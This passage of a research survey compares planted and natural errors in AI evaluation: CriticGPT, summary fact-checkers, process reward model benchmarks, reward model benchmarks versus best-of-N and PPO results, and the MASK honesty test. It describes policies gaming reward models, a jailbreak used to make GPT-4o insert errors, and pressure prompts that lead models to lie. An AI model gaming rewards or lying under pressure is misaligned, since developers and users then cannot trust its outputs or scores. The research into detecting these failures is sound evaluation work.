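How closely planted faults resemble real ones also depends on who plants them. Andrews (2005) found that mutants made by a tool were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. OpenAI later found the same difference in code written by ChatGPT.

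### OpenAI's CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted bugs both to train it and to test it.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an existing LLM critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. The full system also searches through 28 candidate critiques for one that combines a high score with enough comments. The "RL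 only" version omits this search.

The researchers tested the critics on two sets of bugs. The inserted bugs came from the same procedure as the training data. The detected bugs were in ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked down during ordinary data collection, noting what was wrong. Inserted bugs were more severe on average. They were also harder to find, since human reviewers wrote a comprehensive critique less often when the bug was inserted.

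The RL-only version clearly beat ChatGPT on inserted bugs. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few. On detected bugs, contractors preferred the full system's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time, but the RL-only version could leave out clear and severe problems more often than ChatGPT did. A developer who tested only on inserted bugs would not have discovered this.

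McAleese and colleagues give two reasons. The RL-only version was more cautious, so it made fewer false claims but also missed more errors, and it had received less training than ChatGPT. An appendix adds a third, that the model learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

The RL-only version made fewer false claims and found more of the detected bugs than a ChatGPT model with a similar amount of training. Practice on planted bugs therefore helped with real ones, though not enough to match a ChatGPT model that had trained for longer.

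The researchers also trained critics only on critiques of unmodified code. These did much worse on both sets of bugs in an automated evaluation that used GPT-4 instead of human raters. This is probably because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had not been told what the bug was, and their inconsistent rankings produced a worse reward model. If so, the planted bugs were useful because the contractors knew what they were, even though they were not typical of ChatGPT's mistakes.

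To check that the inserted bugs were not trivial to spot, the researchers trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models did poorly, and larger ones did better. The larger models may have succeeded by finding the bugs themselves, but the small models' poor results suggest that the editing left no obvious traces. The classifiers' results also poorly predicted which bugs the critics could find. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

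The detected bugs are not a fair sample of real bugs either, because they include only what somebody noticed, as do errors collected from user complaints. The researchers ran the RL-only critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a substantially lower rating in 6% of cases. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the first covers only answers the critic had flagged, but they suggest that raters miss many errors. These missed errors could well be as hard to find as the inserted ones.

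Another experiment avoided this selection by using tests to identify incorrect code, so nobody had to notice the bugs first. The researchers collected ChatGPT solutions to difficult competition problems, including some that passed the official tests and some that failed. Contractors saw one of each and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search, did not help them significantly. The bugs were natural, but they came only from problems that ChatGPT rarely solved.

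### Errors in summaries

News summaries allow a more direct comparison because researchers have sorted both planted and real errors in them into types. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) studied summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. The CNN/Daily Mail summaries are several sentences long and stay close to the article, while XSum's are one-sentence summaries of BBC articles that rephrase much more freely.

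The real errors differed greatly between the two sources. On XSum, 60% of the errors made by BART, a leading summarisation model at the time, consisted of information that was not in the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, most errors came from shortening or merging sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

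Neither of two methods for making synthetic errors reproduced these patterns. One used a program to swap names, numbers and pronouns, add "not", or insert noise. Almost all of its errors about events came from swapped pronouns. The other took a paraphrasing model's tenth-best rewording of a correct summary, assuming it would probably contain a mistake. This method belongs with induced output, because the model wrote the errors but the researchers chose outputs that were likely to be wrong.

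Goyal and Durrett trained three kinds of error detector on each type of material. The detectors were consistently more than 90% accurate on synthetic errors held back from training. The table shows the best detector's accuracy on real summaries, adjusted so that guessing gives 50%.

| Training material | Real CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Real XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words and other simple edits | 76.7% | 53.6% |
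| Low-ranked paraphrases | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| 2,000 real XSum summaries, labelled by people | 55.9% | 78.7% |

Accuracy was above 90% on the held-back synthetic errors but little better than chance on XSum. The paraphrases were meant to be closer to real errors, but they gave no clear advantage over the crude swaps. Training on real XSum summaries worked on XSum but barely beat guessing on CNN/Daily Mail, so natural errors from a different source can be as misleading as planted ones.

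### When the errors match but the situation doesn't

A natural remedy is to study a model's mistakes and plant the same ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) did this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They tried to teach three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to notice and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku.

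For multiplication, researchers looked at the mistakes that trained models made and wrote a program to imitate them. For example, if the correct step was 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252, the program might introduce a carrying error and change the result to 106,252. In the training data, the planted error was followed by a statement that the model had made a mistake and then by the correct step. The models learned to produce the statement and the correction, but not the error.

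The researchers collected 100 faulty multiplications from each model. For each one, they ran the error-planting program 10,000 times at the point where the model first went wrong. The program reproduced the exact wrong step at least once in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

The training still failed to carry over. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, two models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing. The next table shows how often the trained models recognised planted errors and real ones. The real errors came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

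| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Real errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The Gemma result is the most informative because the program had reproduced 99% of that model's multiplication errors. The researchers did not measure this coverage for Sudoku, so errors missing from the training data might explain some of the drop there. Even when Qwen recognised its mistakes in multiplication, it often couldn't fix them. It corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of its own, and in a quarter of the failures it repeated the wrong step.

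Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context. The program planted errors at random places, including many where the model would have got the step right. A model that can work out that the sum is 96,252 can easily recognise 106,252 as wrong. A real error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so when it checks the step it may get the same wrong result and see nothing to correct. The repeated mistakes fit this explanation. Even a complete list of error types leaves out which problems and steps trigger each error.

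This result is mainly about training and about models checking themselves. An evaluator not trained on the planted errors would not have learned to look for them in particular, so its scores on planted and real errors might be closer to each other. An evaluator built on a different model might also miss different errors. But the risk remains when a test has an LLM judge outputs from its own model family.

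The researchers also tried asking LLMs to plant more natural errors. The LLMs often announced that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked implausible. More careful prompts with examples might have solved this.

### Two tests of mathematical reasoning

Two benchmarks make it possible to compare planted and natural errors with the same evaluators. Both test process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, as well as LLM judges. (RewardBench 2, which has both natural and induced factual errors, allows a similar comparison for ordinary reward models.)

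For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions that 12 models from the Qwen and Llama families had written to problems ranging from primary-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the solution correct. The researchers dropped a solution if fewer than three experts agreed after five had checked it. This removed about 30% of the solutions, so the hardest cases to judge are missing.

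In one of the natural errors, a model had to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. It correctly reduced 568° to 208°, but then claimed that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), when the two sides have opposite signs. The claim sounds like a real rule, and the model justified it by saying that cosine is symmetric about 180°.

The experts also found errors in 521 of the 1,700 solutions that had correct final answers. On the hardest set of problems, the share was 51.8%. *Self-Correction Bench* requires each planted mistake to lead to a different answer, so its method would never produce solutions like these.

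*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts with correct solutions from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions with human labels for each step. GPT-4o rewrote them to include one of eight types of flaw, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. A ninth group contains only correct solutions, bringing the total to 6,216 items. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged more than 92% of the changes correct.

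PRMBench has about 750 items for each type of planted flaw, regardless of how common that flaw is in real solutions. Two of the types, redundancy and circular reasoning, need not make a solution wrong. ProcessBench doesn't label error types, because its makers thought sorting them was impractical, so it can't show how many real errors PRMBench's categories cover. According to *GPRM* (2026), PRMBench requires an evaluator to find all the faulty steps, while ProcessBench requires only the earliest.

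Nine evaluators, all now old, appear in both papers, so their rankings can be compared. The scores are on different scales, and random guessing gives 50 on PRMBench.

| Evaluator | ProcessBench, all problems | ProcessBench, MATH problems only | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 88.9 | 68.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 78.7 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 63.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 45.5 | 52.1 | 57.4 |
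| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 53.6 | 65.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 48.0 | 61.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | 29.5 | 47.0 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 54.4 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 26.6 | 33.8 | 54.2 |

The rank correlation between the first and last columns is 0.83. Both benchmarks rank o1-mini first and the same three models at the bottom, but they rank the models in between differently. QwQ scores 29 points higher than Skywork-PRM-7B on ProcessBench and 1.5 points lower on PRMBench.

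Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of problems rather than from how the errors were made. PRM800K uses problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, while about 59% of ProcessBench comes from harder olympiad-level sets on which the Skywork models do badly. If the comparison uses only ProcessBench's MATH problems, the correlation rises to 0.92.

Both correlations are imprecise. With nine evaluators, a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.96. One score is also in doubt, because a second table in the PRMBench paper lists Skywork-PRM-7B at 36.2 instead of 65.1. With the lower score, both correlations would be about 0.7. The planted errors separate strong evaluators from weak ones fairly well, but they are less reliable for choosing between two of similar strength.

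Song and colleagues also checked whether a process reward model's PRMBench score predicts how well it picks the best of eight answers. Across seven models, the rank correlation was −0.05. This is weak evidence against the planted errors, because all seven picked a correct answer between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time, which left almost no difference to predict. The task also counts a correct final answer as a success even if the reasoning is wrong.

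Later work has used the two benchmarks together. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a new way to label training data beat an older method on both, so planted and natural errors led to the same conclusion in that case. Reusing old seeds can cause a practical problem, however. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves the many process reward models trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench results because they may have seen the original solutions. *LSR-Ben* (2026) rates ProcessBench higher than PRMBench for the range of solutions it covers. PRMBench's planted errors can vary, but most of the surrounding text comes from a single collection.

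### Errors in research papers

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested several AI systems that review research papers, using both real papers and papers with injected errors. The most successful was OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the Chicago Human+AI Lab (not from OpenAI) that can run on different models.

The real papers came from two machine-learning conferences. Nobody had a complete list of their errors, so the researchers used citations, awards and review scores to form a stronger and a weaker group. A system succeeded on a pair if it made more comments on the weaker paper. For the other test, one LLM injected errors into papers from eight fields, and another filtered out changes that looked like typos or were not errors. OpenAIReview, running on GPT-5.5, succeeded on 83% of the pairs of real papers and found 71.6% of the injected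 errors. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5.

The same model ranked first on both tests, but the order of the others differed. Grok-4.1-Fast came second on real papers with 80% and fourth on injected errors with 52.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last on real papers with 60% and third on injected errors with 55.8%. The rank correlation across the six models is 0.54. With so few models, this estimate is too uncertain to show whether the two tests generally rank models similarly. The tests also measure different things, since a paper can be free of errors and still get few citations.

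The researchers manually checked 40 injected errors. They judged 33 to be valid, 5 to be ambiguous and 2 not to be errors. Together, the six models found 83.3% of the injected errors, and some of the 16.7% they missed may not have been errors.

The valid errors still cover only part of what reviewers look for. The injected errors were wrong equations, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experiments, but reviewers also comment on novelty, which is hard to remove from a paper that has it. When the researchers sorted comments on real papers by topic, human reviewers had written 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and other matters that concern the whole paper.

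Nguyen and colleagues also worry that LLMs may plant the errors that LLMs find easiest to notice. The detection rates could then overstate how often the errors that matter most to experts are detected. Their check of 40 items doesn't settle this, because an error can be valid without being typical.

The researchers also could not use the injected errors to measure false alarms, because a comment on an unaltered passage might be a mistake by the system or might identify a real flaw already in the paper. False alarms turned out to be important when the researchers offered OpenAIReview to the public. Users voted on only 2.5% of its comments and liked more than they disliked. But of the 283 comments they disliked, an LLM judge classed 38.5% as false alarms and another 17.3% as trivial complaints.

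## Which material predicts how a reward model performs in use?

Developers use reward models both to choose between responses and to train language models, and a benchmark can predict how well a reward model works for one of these uses without predicting how well it works for the other.

### Choosing responses and training on scores

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the top-scoring response is used, so a reward model can have high pairwise accuracy and still choose badly. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct, which makes 48 pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. If one incorrect response scores above all four correct ones and the other 11 score below them, the reward model ranks 44 of the 48 pairs correctly, or 92%, but picks a wrong answer.

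In reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores train the language model, called the policy. Most of the studies here use the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm. The policy becomes more likely to write the kind of response that scores well, so it can drift towards responses unlike any in the benchmark, including ones that the reward model overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that the reward model's score almost always rises during this training, but true quality improves only for a while and then often falls.

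In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well in best-of-N selection, but policies trained on two of them with PPO quickly got worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticises accuracy as a measure of reward models because accuracy counts every error as harmful, although errors affect training in different ways. For example, overrating a response that the policy never writes does no damage.

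### Rewording the test

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the items of RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark for reward models, in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes used templates, such as adding quotation marks around the text. Others imitated everyday noise with paraphrases, typos or speech-recognition errors, and the rest were specific to code, mathematics or safety.

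RewardBench's mathematics items had a formatting artifact. Every correct solution gave its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one gave it under an "Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

The order of the reward models changed too. Of seven reward models that output a numerical score, the one with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. (This doesn't show how far it fell, and the leaders may have been close together.)

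The researchers then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. Training minimised the average of:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here r is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, y is the response, ỹ is its paraphrase and s is the response's rating in the training data. The second term penalises a difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase, and α, set to 10, weights this penalty. The table compares the resulting reward model with one trained in the ordinary way.

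| Items | Original: ordinary training | Original: paraphrase training | Altered: ordinary training | Altered: paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Ordinary training does better on the original items in all four rows, while paraphrase training does better on the altered items in three. To test the reward models in use, the researchers had each one select from 64 responses and also fine-tuned language models on the selected responses. An LLM judge preferred the results of paraphrase training in every setting, up to 59% of the time. The altered items therefore predicted performance in use better, but this is a single comparison between two reward models, and the same LLM, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, wrote the paraphrases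 and judged the results.

### Testing for systematic weakness

A reward model may become less confident in the better response without changing its preference. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a paired test, which records how much the probability that the two scores imply for the better response drops when the pair is altered. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so an average drop of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an effect size of 0.4.

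To check whether a drop is due to chance, the method randomly flips the signs of the individual drops over many rounds. If the alteration had no systematic effect, rises and drops would be equally likely, and the flipped data would often give a result as large as the real one. If c of B rounds give a result at least that large, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). For example, 4 out of 999 gives 0.005. The method also adjusts for testing several alterations at once, since one might look significant by luck.

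The researchers applied ten alterations to chat items and tested 26 reward models. Changing the responses harmed the models' performance more than changing the prompts. Translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Faulty items could explain some of the synonym effect, because a correct and an incorrect response may differ by one technical term, and a synonym program could change that term.

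Zang and colleagues tested whether the audit predicts training results, using five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. With each reward model, they trained one policy with PPO in ordinary conditions and another in altered conditions, then had GPT-5 compare the two. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk score and the win rate of the policy trained in altered conditions was −0.881, so the alterations tended to harm policies more when the reward model was riskier.

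This result has limited generality because the altered training used the same kinds of change as the audit, and its prompts came from the same chat items. The reward models were also chosen from the two extremes, which tends to inflate a correlation. Each comparison was between two policies trained with the same reward model, so it shows how much alterations harm each reward model, not which one trains the best policy.

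A reward model can grade reworded answers consistently and still perform badly in use. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that rewording a correct solution barely changed the grade process reward models gave it, but that the models often missed deliberately corrupted reasoning. A policy trained on their grades earned nearly perfect scores but got the mathematics right less than 4% of the time.

### Wrong answers in better formatting

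*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combined subtle errors with changes of style. One reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" incorrectly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the incorrect sentence.

RM-Bench contains induced errors in chat responses and natural errors in mathematics and code, which make up more than half of the items. For chat, the researchers used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o add errors. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o then rewrote both responses to produce three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting.

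Pairing the correct response in each of the three styles with the wrong response in each gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers the three in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style, and "easy" accuracy covers the three in which the correct one does. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy, scored 89.0% on the easy comparisons and 46.6% on the hard ones. The 46.6% is this one model's score, although the paper's abstract presents it as an average for leading models. The average for the 20 best reward models is almost the same, at 46.0%.

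The change of style affected the models' ranking as well as the difficulty of the comparisons. Among the top 20 reward models, SOLAR-10.7B came last on the easy comparisons and first on the hard ones, and the rank correlation between the two measures in the published scores is −0.81. Selection exaggerates this negative correlation, because a model with a poor score on one measure needed a good score on the other to reach the top 20. Even so, a test in which the correct answers are usually the more elaborate ones would wrongly reward a preference for elaborate style.

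Liu and colleagues tested whether RM-Bench predicts the results of training, using four existing reward models and the policies trained with them by PPO. RM-Bench had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The reported p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four reward models in three subjects. With 12 independent points, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly −0.03 to 0.85 and −0.41 to 0.70, so the study can't establish that RM-Bench is the better predictor. The researchers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but same-style accuracy for code, because they said code responses tend to share a style. Choosing different measures for different subjects could have made the result more favourable to RM-Bench.

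### Human votes and unforced errors

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, argue against planted errors because the method of planting determines what the errors look like and where they occur. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), uses natural outputs in two parts:

- The human-preference part has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. The responses come from 20 models.
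- The correctness part uses questions from five existing tests whose answers a program can check. Four models answered each of their sampled questions 32 times. The researchers dropped questions that a model almost always got right or wrong, since these leave a reward model little to choose between.

The researchers then checked the benchmark against real training. They had nine reward models each score 16 responses per prompt for 8,000 prompts, and used the results to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of scoring new ones as the policy changes. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained models and cast 12,190 votes.

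The original model scored 1178, and the trained ones scored from 1172 to 1216. On the usual Elo scale, the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. The model trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model, scored lowest.

PPE's best measures had a correlation of 0.77 with these results, while RewardBench had a negative correlation. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 is also likely to be too high because it is the highest of many correlations, which the researchers calculated across different measures and subjects. The human-preference part of PPE also had an advantage because its votes came from the same website as the final votes. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for style, the human-preference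 part's correlation fell slightly, while the correctness part's did not change.

Accuracy on the natural errors in the correctness part did not reliably predict the final scores on its own. From the published figures, the correlation between average accuracy on these errors and the final scores is about 0.60. Five of the nine reward models are also in RM-Bench's top 20. Of those five, InternLM2-7B-Reward had the lowest accuracy on both RM-Bench and the correctness part, yet training with it produced the best language model.

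The researchers also found that a reward model's scores on its weakest subjects predicted the results better than its average score did. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weakness during training. If so, coverage matters more for reinforcement learning than one would conclude from an average score, because the policy could exploit a type of error that the test material omits.

### One correct solution against nine wrong ones

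RewardBench's mathematics items pair a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from GPT-4. People skip steps, so the correct solutions tend to be shorter, and a reward model can favor them for their length without checking the mathematics. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH to avoid this. According to *AceMath* (2024), GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions, and each is compared with nine incorrect solutions from various models. A reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct one highest.

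Most reward models scored about 30% or lower on RewardMATH, although the best exceeded 95% on RewardBench's version. Much of a drop like this could come from the scoring rule. A reward model that wins 90% of single comparisons would beat all nine independent wrong solutions only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). If every reward model followed this formula, scores would fall sharply but the ranking would stay the same, and so would any rank correlation with performance in use.

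The ranking did change, however. In an example on the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b was near the top on RewardBench, but on RewardMATH it scored below the model that had come last on RewardBench. Its true performance in best-of-N selection also collapsed quickly as the number of candidates grew, as its RewardMATH score would have predicted. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with how much the reward models improved results on mathematics tests, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly.

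The researchers also mixed correct and incorrect solutions from the two benchmarks to see which design choices mattered. The benchmark was more reliable when the solutions differed less in style and when each problem had more wrong solutions. Since models wrote the wrong solutions in both benchmarks, this experiment doesn't compare natural errors with planted ones.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues combined several kinds of material in one benchmark of 1,865 prompts, with responses from 20 models. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished messages from real users. Most items have one correct response and three wrong ones. The table shows where the responses came from.

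| Domain | Prompts | Source of responses | How the researchers checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Natural and induced | Two LLMs had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Natural | Programs |
| Mathematics | 183 | Natural | Majority vote among answers, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Natural and induced | Written criteria, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer an altered prompt | Checked the method, not each item |
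| Ties | 102 | Written by hand with AI help | By hand |

The focus domain falls between synthetic perturbations and naturally sampled outputs. One of its questions is about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and one wrong response discusses the bomb's environmental effects. A model wrote that response as a proper answer to an altered version of the question, so it is wrong only because the researchers paired it with the original. The ties domain tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers, such as different colours of the rainbow.

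Using many models to write the responses helps make a benchmark fair. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, or from its close relatives, so a benchmark with responses from only one model family could favour some reward models over others.

They also compared factuality items with only natural errors, only induced errors, or both. Natural errors were the hardest for reward models. The final set is about 44% natural and 56% induced because natural errors alone would have given too few items.

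A harder test is not necessarily a better predictor, however. The paper also reports correlations above 0.85 between scores on different versions of the factuality items. From the wording, this figure seems to compare items whose four responses all come from one model with items that mix models, so it may not show how closely the natural and induced versions agree on the ranking. Even if it does, similar reward models could still swap ranks at a correlation of 0.85.

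RewardBench 2 reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on the benchmark and their average results in best-of-N selection. The researchers had 113 reward models choose from 16 responses on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills. The 95% confidence interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91 if the models were independent, but many were variants that the researchers had trained. Factuality had the highest correlation of any domain in the benchmark, even though more than half of its wrong responses were deliberately induced.

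PPO gave a different result. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which scored 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 good ones from the policy's own lineage | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 deliberately poor ones from that lineage | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
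| 2 from that lineage, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine good reward models, a 19-point gap on RewardBench 2 made almost no difference to policy performance after PPO. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which may have hidden some differences, because a policy that improved and then collapsed would still be scored at its peak.

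The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-N selection, but they barely improved the Tulu policy in training. Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same base model, so a fairly small difference in lineage was enough to limit the gain. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model. No fixed set of test items can predict how well a reward model will work in training, because that depends on which policy the developer plans to train.

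### The same reward models on five benchmarks

Malik and colleagues also published the 17 reward models' scores on other benchmarks, which allows a more direct comparison of test material. The table gives rank correlations calculated from those scores.

| Benchmark | Material | Correlation with best-of-N | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | Natural | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| RM-Bench | Natural and induced, in rewritten styles | 0.84 | 0.07 |
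| PPE, correctness | Natural | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| RewardBench 2 | Natural, induced and altered prompts | 0.79 | −0.04 |
| RewardBench | Mixed | 0.73 | −0.07 |

All five benchmarks predict best-of-N results fairly well, and none predicts PPO results across different lineages. How well a benchmark predicts depends far more here on the outcome than on the test material. The differences between the benchmarks are too small to rank them, since a correlation of 0.73 across 17 reward models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Two of the deliberately poor reward models came last on every benchmark and on both outcomes, which raises all the correlations. Some benchmarks also share material with the best-of-N tests. For example, PPE's correctness part uses questions from MATH and IFEval, two of the seven tests.

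These results are consistent with the negative correlation Frick and colleagues found for RewardBench. They chose nine popular, high-scoring reward models, whereas the 17 here range from very poor to good. Almost any benchmark can separate broken reward models from good ones, but choosing between several good ones is harder, and that is the choice developers usually face.

### Does the source of the errors matter by itself?

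The benchmarks differ in prompts, subjects, style, number of wrong responses and scoring, so comparing their correlations can't show what natural errors contribute. The factuality experiment by Malik and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the errors' source, but it reports only difficulty and agreement between scores, not how well each version predicts best-of-N or PPO results.

Work from 2026 also doesn't isolate the source of the errors. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, reports a rank correlation of 0.700 with best-of-N results, against 0.633 for RewardBench 2. The p-values imply a sample of only nine reward models, which is too few to distinguish the two correlations, and the benchmarks also differ in subject. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks its scores against both best-of-N and PPO, which is a useful standard for new benchmarks but doesn't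 remove this limitation on its own.

*R-Align* (2026) shows how much scoring can matter when the test items stay the same. It tested reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. On one benchmark, the accuracy of their choices correlated at 0.366 with the results of reinforcement learning, while a score that also required sound reasoning correlated at 0.947. Accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76% across the models, so it could hardly have predicted much, but checking their reasoning revealed differences between them.

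To test the effect of the errors' source directly, researchers would keep the prompts, correct responses, writing models and number of wrong responses the same, and change only whether the errors were natural, induced or edited in. They could match the three versions for length and difficulty, score the same reward models on each, and compare how well each set of scores correlates with best-of-N results. This would take relatively little compute because best-of-N needs no new training, and Malik and colleagues have already run it for 113 reward models. Repeating the test with PPO would take much more compute, since researchers would have to train at least one policy with each reward model, preferably a policy from the reward model's own lineage.

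## Can instructed or trained lies test honesty evaluations?

An altered date makes an answer wrong whatever the model believed, but a statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and the text alone can't show that. For example, the wrong titles that chatbots gave for Kalai's dissertation don't show whether the chatbots believed them. Testers therefore usually pick something the model demonstrably knows and push the model to contradict it, so most lies in honesty tests are induced output.

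### Asking neutrally, then applying pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this approach into a standard procedure. MASK has 1,500 items, each about a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, written by a person, that creates a reason to say something false. It might have to write a press statement for a company with something to hide.
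2. The tester asks the model about the same proposition three times without any pressure. For yes/no propositions, two related questions check that the answers fit together. If the answers vary, the model counts as having no belief.
3. An LLM judge works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the pressured statement with the belief.

A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model believes, whether or not the statement is true. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 3% and says so under pressure is therefore inaccurate but honest.

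The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic labels agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. That agreement is good enough to tell a model that lies in 63% of cases from one that lies in 27%, the highest and lowest rates among ten models in the original results. It is less satisfactory for testing a lie detector, because the test needs a correct label on each response.

Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard counts evasive answers as not lying, along with answers from a model that has no stable belief. Such answers make up about 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model. A model with no consistent beliefs would therefore get a perfect honesty score on the items that check for beliefs. The other 27% of items don't check. Their prompts supply the facts, and the test assumes that the model accepts them.

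The best models on the leaderboard now have honesty scores of about 96%. Some of this improvement could be because the prompt writers tested their prompts on seven models from 2024 and looked for ones that made those models lie. As with AdvGLUE, items selected against particular models may be less informative about later ones.

Developers rely on these scores. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses the MASK lie rate as its measure of deception. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI set a limit of 50% and soon afterwards released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that the model was for coding and that few people would use it as a general assistant.

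### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

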